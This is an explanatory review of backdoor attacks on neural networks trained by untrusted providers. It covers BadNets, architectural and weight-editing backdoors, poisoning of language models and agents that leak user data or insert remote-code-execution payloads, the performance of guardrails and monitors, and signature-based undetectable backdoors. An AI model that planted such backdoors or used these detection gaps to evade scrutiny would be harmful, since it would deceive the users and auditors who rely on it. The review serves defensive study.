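# Backdoored neural networks from an outsourced training provider: attacks, checks and evidence

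## Outsourced training and what an accuracy test can show

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, and it can take so much computing power that many organisations pay someone else to do it. The user is whoever orders the network and decides whether to deploy it, and the provider is whoever trains it. A provider may be dishonest, or an intruder may have compromised its systems. In either case, the user may receive a network with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret feature called the trigger. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a document or a change to an image too small to notice. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

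According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel planted the first hidden trojan in a neural network in 2013. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked out what the idea means for outsourced training, and later papers borrow their account of the two parties. As a sign of demand, they report that the hourly price of one of Amazon's 16-processor machines reached $144, the maximum possible, two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Users outsource because they lack the computing power or the skill, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), and which of these they lack matters a good deal for what they can check afterwards. The practice has since spread to language models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that customers have adapted hundreds of thousands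 of models through OpenAI's service alone.

### The transaction and its acceptance test

The user first fixes an architecture F: the number of layers, the size of each, and the non-linear function that each layer applies. The user sends this description and a training dataset to the provider, who returns a set of weights, Θ′. The user in Gu and colleagues' account does not fully trust the provider, and so keeps a held-out set, D_valid, of labelled examples that the provider never sees. The user runs the delivered network on these examples and accepts it only if

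A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a*

where A is the share of examples that the network labels correctly and a* is a target accuracy. The target can come from the user's knowledge of the task, from a service agreement, or from the score of a simpler network that the user trains in-house. An in-house baseline is a loose standard. The user is presumably paying for something better than the baseline, so a provider could sacrifice some accuracy and still pass.

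A dishonest provider returns weights Θ_adv where an honest one would have returned Θ_hon. Let P(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and P(x) = 0 if it does not. The provider then has two goals:

- **Pass the test.** A(F_Θadv, D_valid) ≥ a*, which the provider must achieve without access to D_valid.
- **Control the triggered inputs.** For every x with P(x) = 1, the network outputs l(x), a label that the provider has chosen and that differs from the output of the honest network.

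This covers a provider who wants one particular wrong answer and one who will accept any wrong answer. Gu and colleagues showed that a provider can achieve both goals at once. For instance, their road-sign network reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

Each of the two goals has its own measurement. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) computes the success rate on triggered inputs from every class except the attacker's target class, since inputs already in that class would inflate the figure. In the paper's set-up, the user holds the clean test set and the attacker holds the triggered one, so the user can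 measure clean accuracy but cannot measure the attack success rate without first finding the trigger.

The same two measures can be adapted to AI agents, which act on web pages and software tools instead of labelling images. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) replace accuracy with the share of tasks the agent completes. They count an attack as successful and stealthy when both that share and the attack success rate are high.

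### What the provider controls and what the user holds

The provider in *BadNets* can change anything about the training procedure. For example, it can add examples with false labels to the training data, alter settings such as the learning rate, or write the final weights by hand. Guo and colleagues note that a provider can also redesign the loss function, the quantity that training reduces, to make the backdoor easier to implant.

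The architecture is the only thing that Gu and colleagues assume the provider cannot change. If the provider could choose it, the simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger, plus a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is present. With the architecture fixed, the provider has to find weights that make the user's own network perform both the normal task and the backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) drops this restriction. Its attacker supplies both the architecture and the weights, and the user still checks only performance on the desired dataset.

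The provider also has a less obvious means of control, the random numbers that training algorithms use to set the starting weights, among other things. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for certain simple kinds of network, a provider can plant a backdoor by tampering only with these numbers, while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. The backdoor is undetectable in the formal sense that no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing whether the network has one.

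The user can act only after delivery. Guo and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the user can only submit inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where the user can also read the architecture and every weight. A careful user might also have several other resources that allow further checks.

| What the user holds | Checks that become possible | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Accuracy testing; screening live inputs for suspicious features | The user sees only the answers to the questions asked |
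| A clean held-out set | Accuracy testing; raw material for detecting or removing a backdoor | The set almost certainly contains no trigger |
| The weights | Weight analysis (looking for statistical signs of a backdoor without running the network); efficient trigger inversion (searching by optimization for an input pattern that would act as a trigger); pruning and retraining | The user must know what a suspicious weight or pattern looks like |
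| The training data | Retraining; comparing a record of the training with what should have happened | The provider may have trained on something else |
| A reference model (a trusted network, such as the public base model) | Comparing outputs, internal activity or weights with those of the delivered network | Honest training also produces differences |
| Computing power | Retraining in part; replaying selected training steps; training many small networks for comparison | A user with enough of it would not need the provider |

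Many published defences search the training data for poisoned examples. This helps a user who trained on data collected from strangers, but it does little for a user who sent clean data to a provider, because the provider can add poisoned examples after receiving the data and never show them to anyone. Guo and colleagues therefore rule out these defences when the attacker is the trainer.

A user can check more with a combination of these items than with any one alone. With the weights and a clean held-out set, the user can run trigger inversion and try to remove a backdoor, using accuracy to measure how much the removal damaged the network. With the training data, an agreed algorithm and a trusted starting point, the user has a specific computation to audit, provided that the agreement also covers the random numbers. Without an agreed algorithm, a user with the same data and weights can only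 inspect the finished network. Researchers usually score such inspections by AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks backdoored networks above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

### Four kinds of outsourcing

When a user outsources only the computation, the user specifies the architecture, the algorithm and the data, and the provider contributes hardware. This is the easiest case to audit, because the user has specified what the provider should do. Goldwasser and colleagues think that cryptographic proofs of correct training could help here. The random numbers used in training would have to come from the user, from the provider with a proof that it drew them properly, or from a group of servers, at least one of which is honest. Producing the proofs also takes the provider considerably more work than the training itself.

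A user who lacks the skill to design a network leaves the architecture and training recipe to the provider, as well as the training itself. Proof that the provider followed its own recipe is then of limited use, since the recipe may contain the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this setting considerably harder and leave it to future work. It seems to us common in practice, since lack of skill is a standard reason to outsource.

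A user may take a pre-trained network from a provider and train it further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues give the attacker two goals in this case. The adapted network must score well on the user's new task, and it must still misbehave on triggered inputs from that task. The provider has less control than when it does all the training, because the user performs the last stage on data the provider may never see, but a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an experiment in which a backdoor made a language model leak its system prompt (the operator's private instructions) whenever the input met a condition on its length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The adapted model scored 91.55% on the news task, against 91.68% for one adapted from a clean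 base, a gap too small to make a user reject the model. The experiment covered only one backdoor and one pair of tasks, so the 40% should not be read as typical.

With proprietary language models, the customer often uploads data and gets access to a tuned model through an interface, but never receives the weights and so cannot analyze them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), for example, describes a scanner that does not work on such models because it needs the model files. Unlike in the other arrangements, the network in use today may also not be the one the user tested last month. Jin and colleagues stress that a provider can carry out the fine-tuning faithfully and misbehave later, when it serves the model, so a check on one stage does not cover the other. They propose a scheme that lets the user check more than the model's answers. The provider commits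 in advance to cryptographic fingerprints of its intermediate results, and the user later has randomly chosen pieces of the computation repeated inside secure hardware on the provider's side, which keeps the weights secret.

### Why a held-out set misses the trigger

Suppose that an ordinary input contains the trigger with probability p, and that the user tests the network on n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance that one test input is free of the trigger is 1 − p. The chance that all of them are is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the test includes at least one triggered input is

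1 − (1 − p)^n

If a trigger occurs naturally in one input out of 10 million, the formula gives about a 0.1% chance that a test set of 10,000 examples contains it, so about one in a thousand users with test sets of this size would be expected to run the trigger.

A user would probably not notice a single triggered input in a test set of 10,000, because it lowers the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A network that is 95% accurate already makes about 500 ordinary errors on such a test, and its measured accuracy varies by roughly 0.2 percentage points from one test set to the next by chance.

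A larger test set does not make the method work. For a 95% chance of including at least one triggered input, the user would need about 3/p correctly labelled examples, which is 30 million here. A network with 95% accuracy would get about 1.5 million of those wrong for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

A stricter threshold fails too. If the backdoored network agrees with the honest one on every input without the trigger, their true accuracies differ by at most p, the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger. To tell the networks apart by accuracy, the user would have to know the honest network's accuracy to within one part in 10 million. Goldwasser and colleagues show formally that a backdoor can be undetectable only if triggered inputs make up a vanishing share of ordinary inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, likewise defines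 a trojan's trigger as one that "must be rare in the normal operating environment".

The provider chooses the trigger, so it has a lot of influence over p. If the trigger were a specific setting of 40 independent, evenly distributed input bits, p would be about one in a trillion. Physical triggers give the provider less freedom. A sticker has to work from different distances and in different light, and the more variation a backdoor tolerates, the more innocent inputs may activate it. In language models, Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often activate the backdoor, and that in some models a single token (a word or fragment of a word) from the phrase is enough. p should therefore count every input that activates the backdoor, which can make it well above the frequency of the exact trigger.

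This weakens the first half of the argument more than the second. If that looseness makes the trigger a thousand times more common, at one input in 10,000, the test set has a 63% chance of including at least one input with the trigger. The expected effect on measured accuracy is still only 0.01 percentage points, and the user has no reason to single out any resulting error from the other 500.

An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a rough idea of the sparsity. The researchers had a language model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter generate 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether the trigger would appear. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have activated the backdoor. The result does not estimate p, because the model wrote these texts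 and p concerns inputs from users.

For some triggers, p is zero. *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which fine-tuning the model triggers the backdoor. No input to the delivered network can reveal such a backdoor. The paper also cites triggers made of several short strings scattered across a conversation, which a test of isolated questions would miss.

An accuracy test is still worth running. It catches a provider who did careless or incomplete work, and it catches attacks that reduce the network's overall performance, which NIST says are usually visible in standard performance metrics. Gu and colleagues give an example from collaborative training, where many parties contribute to one network. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. These errors would occur on ordinary inputs of that class, so a validation set would expose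 them. A backdoor escapes the test by causing errors only on inputs that the user does not have.

### Poisoned data, adversarial examples and malicious files

An outsider can produce the same kind of backdoor through **data poisoning**, by planting corrupted examples where an honest trainer will collect them, for instance on public websites. *NNoculation* (2020) separates the two cases by who trains the network and who has the training set. A victim of data poisoning trains the network and has all the examples, without knowing which are corrupted, whereas a victim of a dishonest provider has only a small clean set for validation. The outsider also has to make the poisoned examples look innocent in case the trainer inspects them, while a provider can use crude ones. Because a provider may also poison data, the term alone does not identify the attacker. Results on outsiders set a lower limit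 for the provider's case, since a provider can do anything an outsider can do with a few corrupted examples. Defences carry over less easily, because the provider's victim does not have the training data.

**An adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Honestly trained networks have this weakness, and Gu and colleagues compare it to a bug, whereas a backdoor is put there deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues list more exact differences for the backdoors they construct. Anyone may be able to find and exploit an adversarial example, but using the backdoor takes a secret key. A training method guaranteed to prevent adversarial examples would not protect a user whose provider departed from it undetectably, and verifying the training procedure would not be enough without also verifying the random numbers. The backdoor can also work with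 much smaller alterations. For an input with d components, natural adversarial examples need a change of size around √d, while the backdoor needs about d^ε for some small ε. With a million components and ε = 0.1, those sizes are roughly 1,000 and 4.

Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that changes a network's answer. Clean networks have such patterns too, so finding one does not establish a backdoor. A detector also has to show that the pattern is unusual.

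**Malicious code in a model file** is a conventional software attack. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run a program on the user's computer when the user loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, and the newer SafeTensors format prevents it from running. However, the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that SafeTensors does not prevent malicious behaviour by the model itself. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers in an ordinary file. NIST likewise says that scanning model files addresses some supply-chain risks, but that poisoned models require new approaches.

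Many downloadable language models come with a chat template, a short script that arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads a model, rewrites its template to react to a trigger, and uploads the result for others to use. The attacker needs no access to the training and does not change the weights. To the person typing the trigger, the attack would look much like any other backdoor, but analyzing the weights would not reveal it. A user who has the original release could find the change by comparing the two templates.

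## Laboratory attacks: accurate networks with planted backdoors

Researchers can test whether a network can be both accurate and backdoored by training it as a dishonest provider would, then testing it as a user would. Unlike the user, they know the trigger, so they can also measure the attack success rate. Gu and colleagues established this approach for outsourced training with experiments on handwritten digits and road signs, and most later work follows it.

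### BadNets

The digit experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images that researchers treat as an easy first test. An honestly trained network of an ordinary design labels 99.5% of the digits correctly. Gu and colleagues kept this design and added training images with a trigger and a false label. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in the original images, so p, the chance that an ordinary input contains the trigger, was zero.

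The researchers first ran a separate attack for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and for some pairs it was slightly below. They gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. In a harder version, the network had to label every triggered digit as the next one up, so it still had to recognize the digit. It gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images. Its error on clean images averaged 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest network, so it would have scored higher on an acceptance test by about two images in 10,000.

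Some filters in the first layer (small pattern detectors applied across the whole image) appeared to respond only to the trigger, which left the others free for reading digits. This partly explains how the networks could learn the backdoor and stay accurate. The two tasks still compete to some extent. As Gu and colleagues raised the share of triggered images in the training data, the backdoor became more reliable and accuracy on clean images fell, though only very slightly on a task this easy.

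Road signs are a harder test because the network has to find a sign in a photograph taken from a car and then classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. Gu and colleagues used a US dataset of 8,612 images and tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and one of a flower. The backdoor was meant to make the network classify stop signs with a trigger on them as speed-limit signs.

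| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Two of the three backdoored networks have almost the same average accuracy as the honest one. However, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell in all three, and by 12 points in the bomb network. A user who checked each class separately, and knew roughly what an honest network should score, might have questioned that result. But Gu and colleagues trained only one such network per trigger, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for some of the gap.

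In another version, the network was meant to give any sign with the trigger a random wrong label. With the yellow square as trigger, it classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The honest network classified 82.0% of signs with the same square correctly, so the square alone accounts for a small part of the lost accuracy. The backdoored network's clean accuracy was 86.4%, which Gu and colleagues call only marginally lower than the honest network's 90.0%, but a user whose service agreement promised 90% would have rejected it.

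The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a physical object can trigger a backdoor learned from digitally edited images.

The last experiment tested whether a backdoor still works after an unsuspecting user adapts the network to a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US network to recognize five categories of Swedish signs. Following common practice, they retrained the final layers from scratch and left the earlier, feature-detecting layers unchanged. The adapted network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one adapted from a US network without a backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

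The backdoor therefore survived but was much weaker, as the adapted network still classified most triggered signs correctly. It could survive easily because the neurons (the network's individual computing units) that responded to the trigger were in a layer that the user did not retrain. When Gu and colleagues amplified those neurons before handing the network over, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The strongest amplification they tried lowered these figures to 30.8% and 59.4%. A provider could thus make the backdoor more damaging, but only by making the adapted network noticeably less accurate on clean signs than an honest one.

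### What the provider can alter

BadNets works mainly by altering the training data. Later attacks use other parts of the process that a provider controls. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* compares three of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing is 10% accurate.

| What the provider altered | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger present |
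|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Training data, as in BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Finished weights, edited directly | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

These are the best results from 50 training runs per attack. Among the networks with at least 75% clean accuracy, the researchers kept the one in which the trigger did the most damage. This is a reasonable way to model a provider, who can also discard failed runs, but it doesn't show how often a single run would succeed.

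Altering the data reduced accuracy the least, by 0.2 points. The attacker's goal in this comparison was also easier than making a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, because any wrong answer counted as a success.

A provider can also change **the training objective** instead of the data. In BadNets, training reduces the total error on clean and triggered images, so the mix of images determines how much weight each of the attacker's two goals gets. A provider who rewrites the loss function can set those weights directly. The provider can also add goals, such as keeping the network's internal activity close to that of an honestly trained network, which would matter if the user plans to inspect it. An outsider who plants examples on a public website can't change the loss function.

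An attacker can even plant a backdoor just by choosing the order of the training examples. *Architectural Backdoors* describes a 2021 attack of this kind, by Ilia Shumailov and others, that uses only genuine data. A user who inspected every training example would find nothing wrong.

**Editing the weights directly** gave the attacker the worst result in the comparison. It lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points, and the network still classified almost a fifth of triggered images correctly. But this method lets the attacker start from a network that someone else has already trained.

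In a more recent attack, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed only ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. He chose neurons that are rarely active in normal use, then had the model work as an agent repairing a server. The model behaved as expected for three turns, until the server returned the trigger, a "connection refused" error. It then instructed the computer to download and run an outside script. Papailiopoulos, who calls the attack Lazarus, said that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered much of the technique autonomously, which suggests that attackers may not need much expertise.

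A user with a trusted copy of the original model could find an edit like this by comparing the two files. This would be harder for a user who had paid a provider to fine-tune the model, because honest fine-tuning also changes weights, and the suspicious changes to ten neurons would be mixed in with the legitimate ones.

All these attacks store the backdoor in the weights, so a user can remove it by discarding the weights and retraining from scratch. An **architectural backdoor** can survive this. The attacker adds a connection that carries the original image straight to a later layer, where a fixed operation checks for the trigger. On an ordinary image, the operation adds approximately zero, and the network trains normally. On a triggered image, it adds large values that disrupt everything the later layers compute. The operation has no adjustable weights, so retraining doesn't change it.

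To test this, the researchers planted backdoors by all three methods in networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with a success rate above 90%. Then, acting as the user, they kept the architectures, reset every weight to a random value and trained the networks on a dataset of faces. The trigger had no more effect on the networks backdoored through poisoned data or edited weights than on a network that had never had a backdoor. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy roughly eightfold, to the level of guessing. The loss of clean accuracy was modest.

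The attacks ranked in the same order of durability in a gentler test, where the user took a network trained on German road signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The architectural backdoor remained effective, the BadNets one faded gradually, and the one made by editing weights disappeared after one pass through the new data.

In the architectural attack, the attacker cannot know what weights the user's retraining will produce, and so cannot choose which wrong answer the network will give. If the operation reacts too often to ordinary images, the network may learn to cancel it out during training. The extra connection is also visible to anyone who examines the design. The attack poses little risk to a user who wrote the architecture and confirms that the delivered network matches it. The risk is higher for users who copy the architecture from someone else's code, particularly since even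 standard designs circulate in slightly different versions.

HAMLOCK, an attack that splits the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it, passed published scanners.

### Language models and coding assistants

While a backdoored image classifier can only return a wrong label, a backdoored language model can write insecure code, and one that works as an agent can run commands or send private data to a stranger. Much of the recent research is about how little poisoned data it takes to produce such behaviour.

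In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted a fairly harmless backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attack worked about equally well at every model size, most clearly with 500 documents. Since developers usually train larger models on more data, an attacker may need to poison a smaller share of it as models grow.

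*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more dangerous backdoor. Zhang trained language models of three sizes from scratch on data that included 0.1% poisoned text, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally on clean inputs. The attack was less successful in the smaller models. It still worked some of the time when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned.

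Both experiments model an outsider who can only plant text where a developer will collect it, so a dishonest provider could do at least as much. Zhang's clean second stage also resembles what happens when a user fine-tunes a compromised base model on good data.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 how cheaply a model can be backdoored by fine-tuning. In a social-media post quoted in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, she says she began with a harmless change to the way a model formats names in JavaScript code. This was very easy, even when she explicitly told the model to use the original format. She then planted a real backdoor. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten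 poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands of their choice on the computer running the code. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones, as in Zhang's experiment.

The cost is the most useful part of this result because it covers fine-tuning an existing model, which many users also pay a provider to do. The demonstration is weaker evidence that such a change would stay hidden. Digital Trends mentions no trigger, and if the model wrote vulnerable code regardless of the request, a competent reviewer could find the flaw in its normal output.

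Two other experiments on code-writing models had clear triggers. For *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert a malicious payload whenever they modified a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but 100% of their outputs on kernel files contained the payload. The trigger in *Poison with Style*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, is a particular code formatting style. The poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when that style was present, and the poisoning had little effect on their normal performance. Safety prompts and a protective form of fine-tuning did not stop the attack.

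Both triggers are common for some users. A kernel developer would activate the AISLE backdoor constantly, and many programmers use software that applies a formatting style automatically. For these users p could be close to 1, which seems to contradict the rule that a trigger must be rare to get past an accuracy test. The backdoors may still pass because tests of code usually check whether a program does its job, and a program with a security hole can do that. A user who tested the same outputs for security would have a much better chance of noticing. AISLE's trigger also lets an attacker target people who work on the kernel, while most users never will and so will have nothing to report.

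### Agents and the manipulated checkpoint

Boisvert and colleagues examined three ways a backdoor can get into an agent. All three involve traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Developers use these records as training data.

- **Poisoned data.** The attacker supplies traces in which a trigger leads to a malicious action.
- **A poisoned environment.** The developer has a stronger model generate the traces, but the attacker has hidden instructions in the websites or tools that it uses. The stronger model obeys them, and the agent learns from the resulting record.
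- **A manipulated checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. The attacker releases one that already contains a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.

The agents did customer service tasks with software tools and tasks on websites. The planted backdoor made them leak information about the user. Directly poisoning 2% of the traces was enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. The poisoned environment contaminated 5% of the tool-use traces, and the resulting agents leaked information in 100% of triggered tasks. For the web tasks, it contaminated 2.3% of the traces, and the agents leaked information in 92% of triggered tasks.

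The manipulated checkpoint is closest to the case of a user who buys a base model and does the last stage of training personally. To create one, Boisvert and colleagues trained a model on data in which half the traces were poisoned, then fine-tuned it on thousands of clean examples. Throughout the fine-tuning, the attack success rate stayed above 90% on the tool-use tasks and near 100% on the web tasks. The agent also got better at its legitimate work, so the fine-tuning was effective but did not remove the backdoor. One likely reason is that clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not teach the model a different response to it.

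This result is much stronger than the one for Swedish road signs, and stronger than the 40% that remained in the *MetaBackdoor* experiment. The heavy poisoning may have helped, and so may the similarity between the two stages, since the developer was training an agent to do more of the same general kind of work. These experiments do not separate the two explanations. They are consistent with the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, in which backdoors in language models persisted through safety training. BadBone, a backdoor that stays inactive until the user adapts the model, passed published scanners.

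Boisvert and colleagues also stress that their backdoored agents looked like an improvement on the base model, which had not been fine-tuned. With direct poisoning, the share of tool-use tasks completed rose from 23% to 39%, and the share of web tasks from 0.6% to 14%. Fine-tuning without the backdoor would presumably have helped too, so these gains do not establish that the backdoor did not reduce performance. They do show that a before-and-after test can be misleading, and a user who outsources fine-tuning may have no other comparison available.

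The paper's summary says that prominent safeguards failed. The detailed results are more mixed:

- Two guardrail models, which screen what an agent reads and does, had no effect on the attack in the tool-use tasks. In the web tasks they reduced its success rate from 100% to 81% and 95%.
- A defence that looks for unusual activity inside the network caught every triggered case. It also raised an alarm on 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all harmless web tasks, apparently because the researchers had calibrated it on a different kind of task.
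- GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers asked to judge each action, caught every attack in the web tasks with no false alarms. In the tool-use tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless behaviour. The larger GPT-5 caught only 29% of the web attacks.

The judge's success on web tasks is encouraging, but a user would have had to know in advance which judge to trust for which task. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. Agents often send data to outside addresses as part of their job, and whether this is malicious depends on what the user asked for.

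*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) examines the same problem in coding agents. The paper comes from Microsoft's security research group and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution and other malicious activity. A person may still review a code-writing model's output before running it, but a coding agent often has permission to run commands itself, which removes that opportunity.

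### What a planted backdoor can establish

One working backdoor is enough to show that an accurate network can be unsafe, and BadNets demonstrated one in 2017. The later experiments are mostly useful for narrowing down what an attack requires. Their cost figures are best read as upper limits for a dishonest provider, because Paxton-Fear had to pay for her own computing time, whereas a provider would use time the user had already bought.

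The loss of accuracy is harder to measure properly, because it requires a clean network trained on the same data in the same way, and preferably several networks of each kind, since scores vary from run to run. Without these, a gap of one or two points could come from the backdoor or from chance. Many of the experiments can show at most that the loss was too small for a typical user to notice.

In these experiments, the researcher plants a backdoor in every network under attack, so an attack success rate of 92% is the chance that a planted backdoor works when triggered. However many laboratory attacks succeed, they don't help to estimate the chance that a given provider has planted a backdoor.

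An attack that beats every defence in a paper may still fail against one the researchers did not try. If Boisvert and colleagues had tested only GPT-5 as a judge, they would have missed how well the smaller model did on the web tasks. Ruling out all efficient defences takes a mathematical proof, which Goldwasser and colleagues supplied for certain backdoors. A defence that works in a paper may also fail later, because an attacker who knows about it can design a backdoor to avoid it.

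## Mathematical proofs: backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the threat with a hypothetical bank that pays a provider, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The network reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on held-out data and finds it accurate. However, Snoogle can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, and sells this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

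Goldwasser and colleagues prove that certain backdoors are undetectable by any test the bank could run in a reasonable time, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The proofs assume that some well-studied problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

### What the definition requires

The definition involves three procedures:

- **Train** is the honest one. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1.
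- **Backdoor** takes the same examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key, bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ that is close to x and gets the opposite answer: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

A trigger in this sense can be different for every input, unlike a sticker or a phrase, and computing it takes the key.

A test A is any procedure that examines a classifier and answers 0 or 1. Its advantage is

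|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

which is 1 for a test that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a password. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows.

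**White-box undetectability** and **black-box undetectability** apply this standard to testers with white-box and black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for a tester who sees only averages, such as the expected error. That tester is like a user who runs an accuracy test and looks only at the score.

**Non-replicability** is a separate property that concerns people who have seen the backdoor in use. Suppose a fraud investigator collects many loan applications, each with its "cleaned" version. The backdoor is non-replicable if this collection does not noticeably help the investigator clean another application, compared with having only the network. The definition includes this comparison because most networks have natural adversarial examples that anyone with the network might find.

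### A backdoor that checks signatures

The first construction works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a software update is genuine. The signer keeps a secret signing key, which is needed to produce a valid signature, and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check one.

Snoogle starts with an honest classifier h and adds a signature checker. The checker reads part of the input as a message w, one bit y as the desired answer, and the remaining bits σ as a possible signature:

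h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To clean an application, Snoogle signs it and writes the signature into bits that hardly matter.

The classifiers h and h̃ can differ only on an input that carries a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible. The tester therefore cannot feasibly tell h̃ from h by querying them. A secure scheme also resists forgers who have already seen many valid signatures, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs at least this assumption.

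Suppose the network checks for a fixed 128-bit secret instead of a signature. One guess succeeds with probability 1/2^128, so 10^12 guesses succeed with probability of about 3 in 10^27. No held-out set could be large enough to make finding the backdoor likely. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version like this, in which the input has to satisfy n secret yes-or-no conditions and Snoogle can satisfy them all by changing at most n components. Anyone who reads such a network can learn the secret and use it, whereas a network that checks signatures contains only the verification key, which does not help a reader sign anything.

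The input has to be long enough to hold the signature, which in common schemes is several hundred bits or more. A photograph can hold that many in the least significant bits of its pixels, but a loan application with five fields probably cannot. The bank example therefore helps explain this construction, but a bank is not a likely victim of it.

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) adapt the design to image classifiers. They assume the same transaction and acceptance test as Gu and colleagues. Their attacker hides the message and signature at fixed pixel positions. The classifier and the signature checker are separate blocks, and a switch selects which one supplies the answer. Since the checker is not involved in training, the classifier is as accurate as one from an honest provider.

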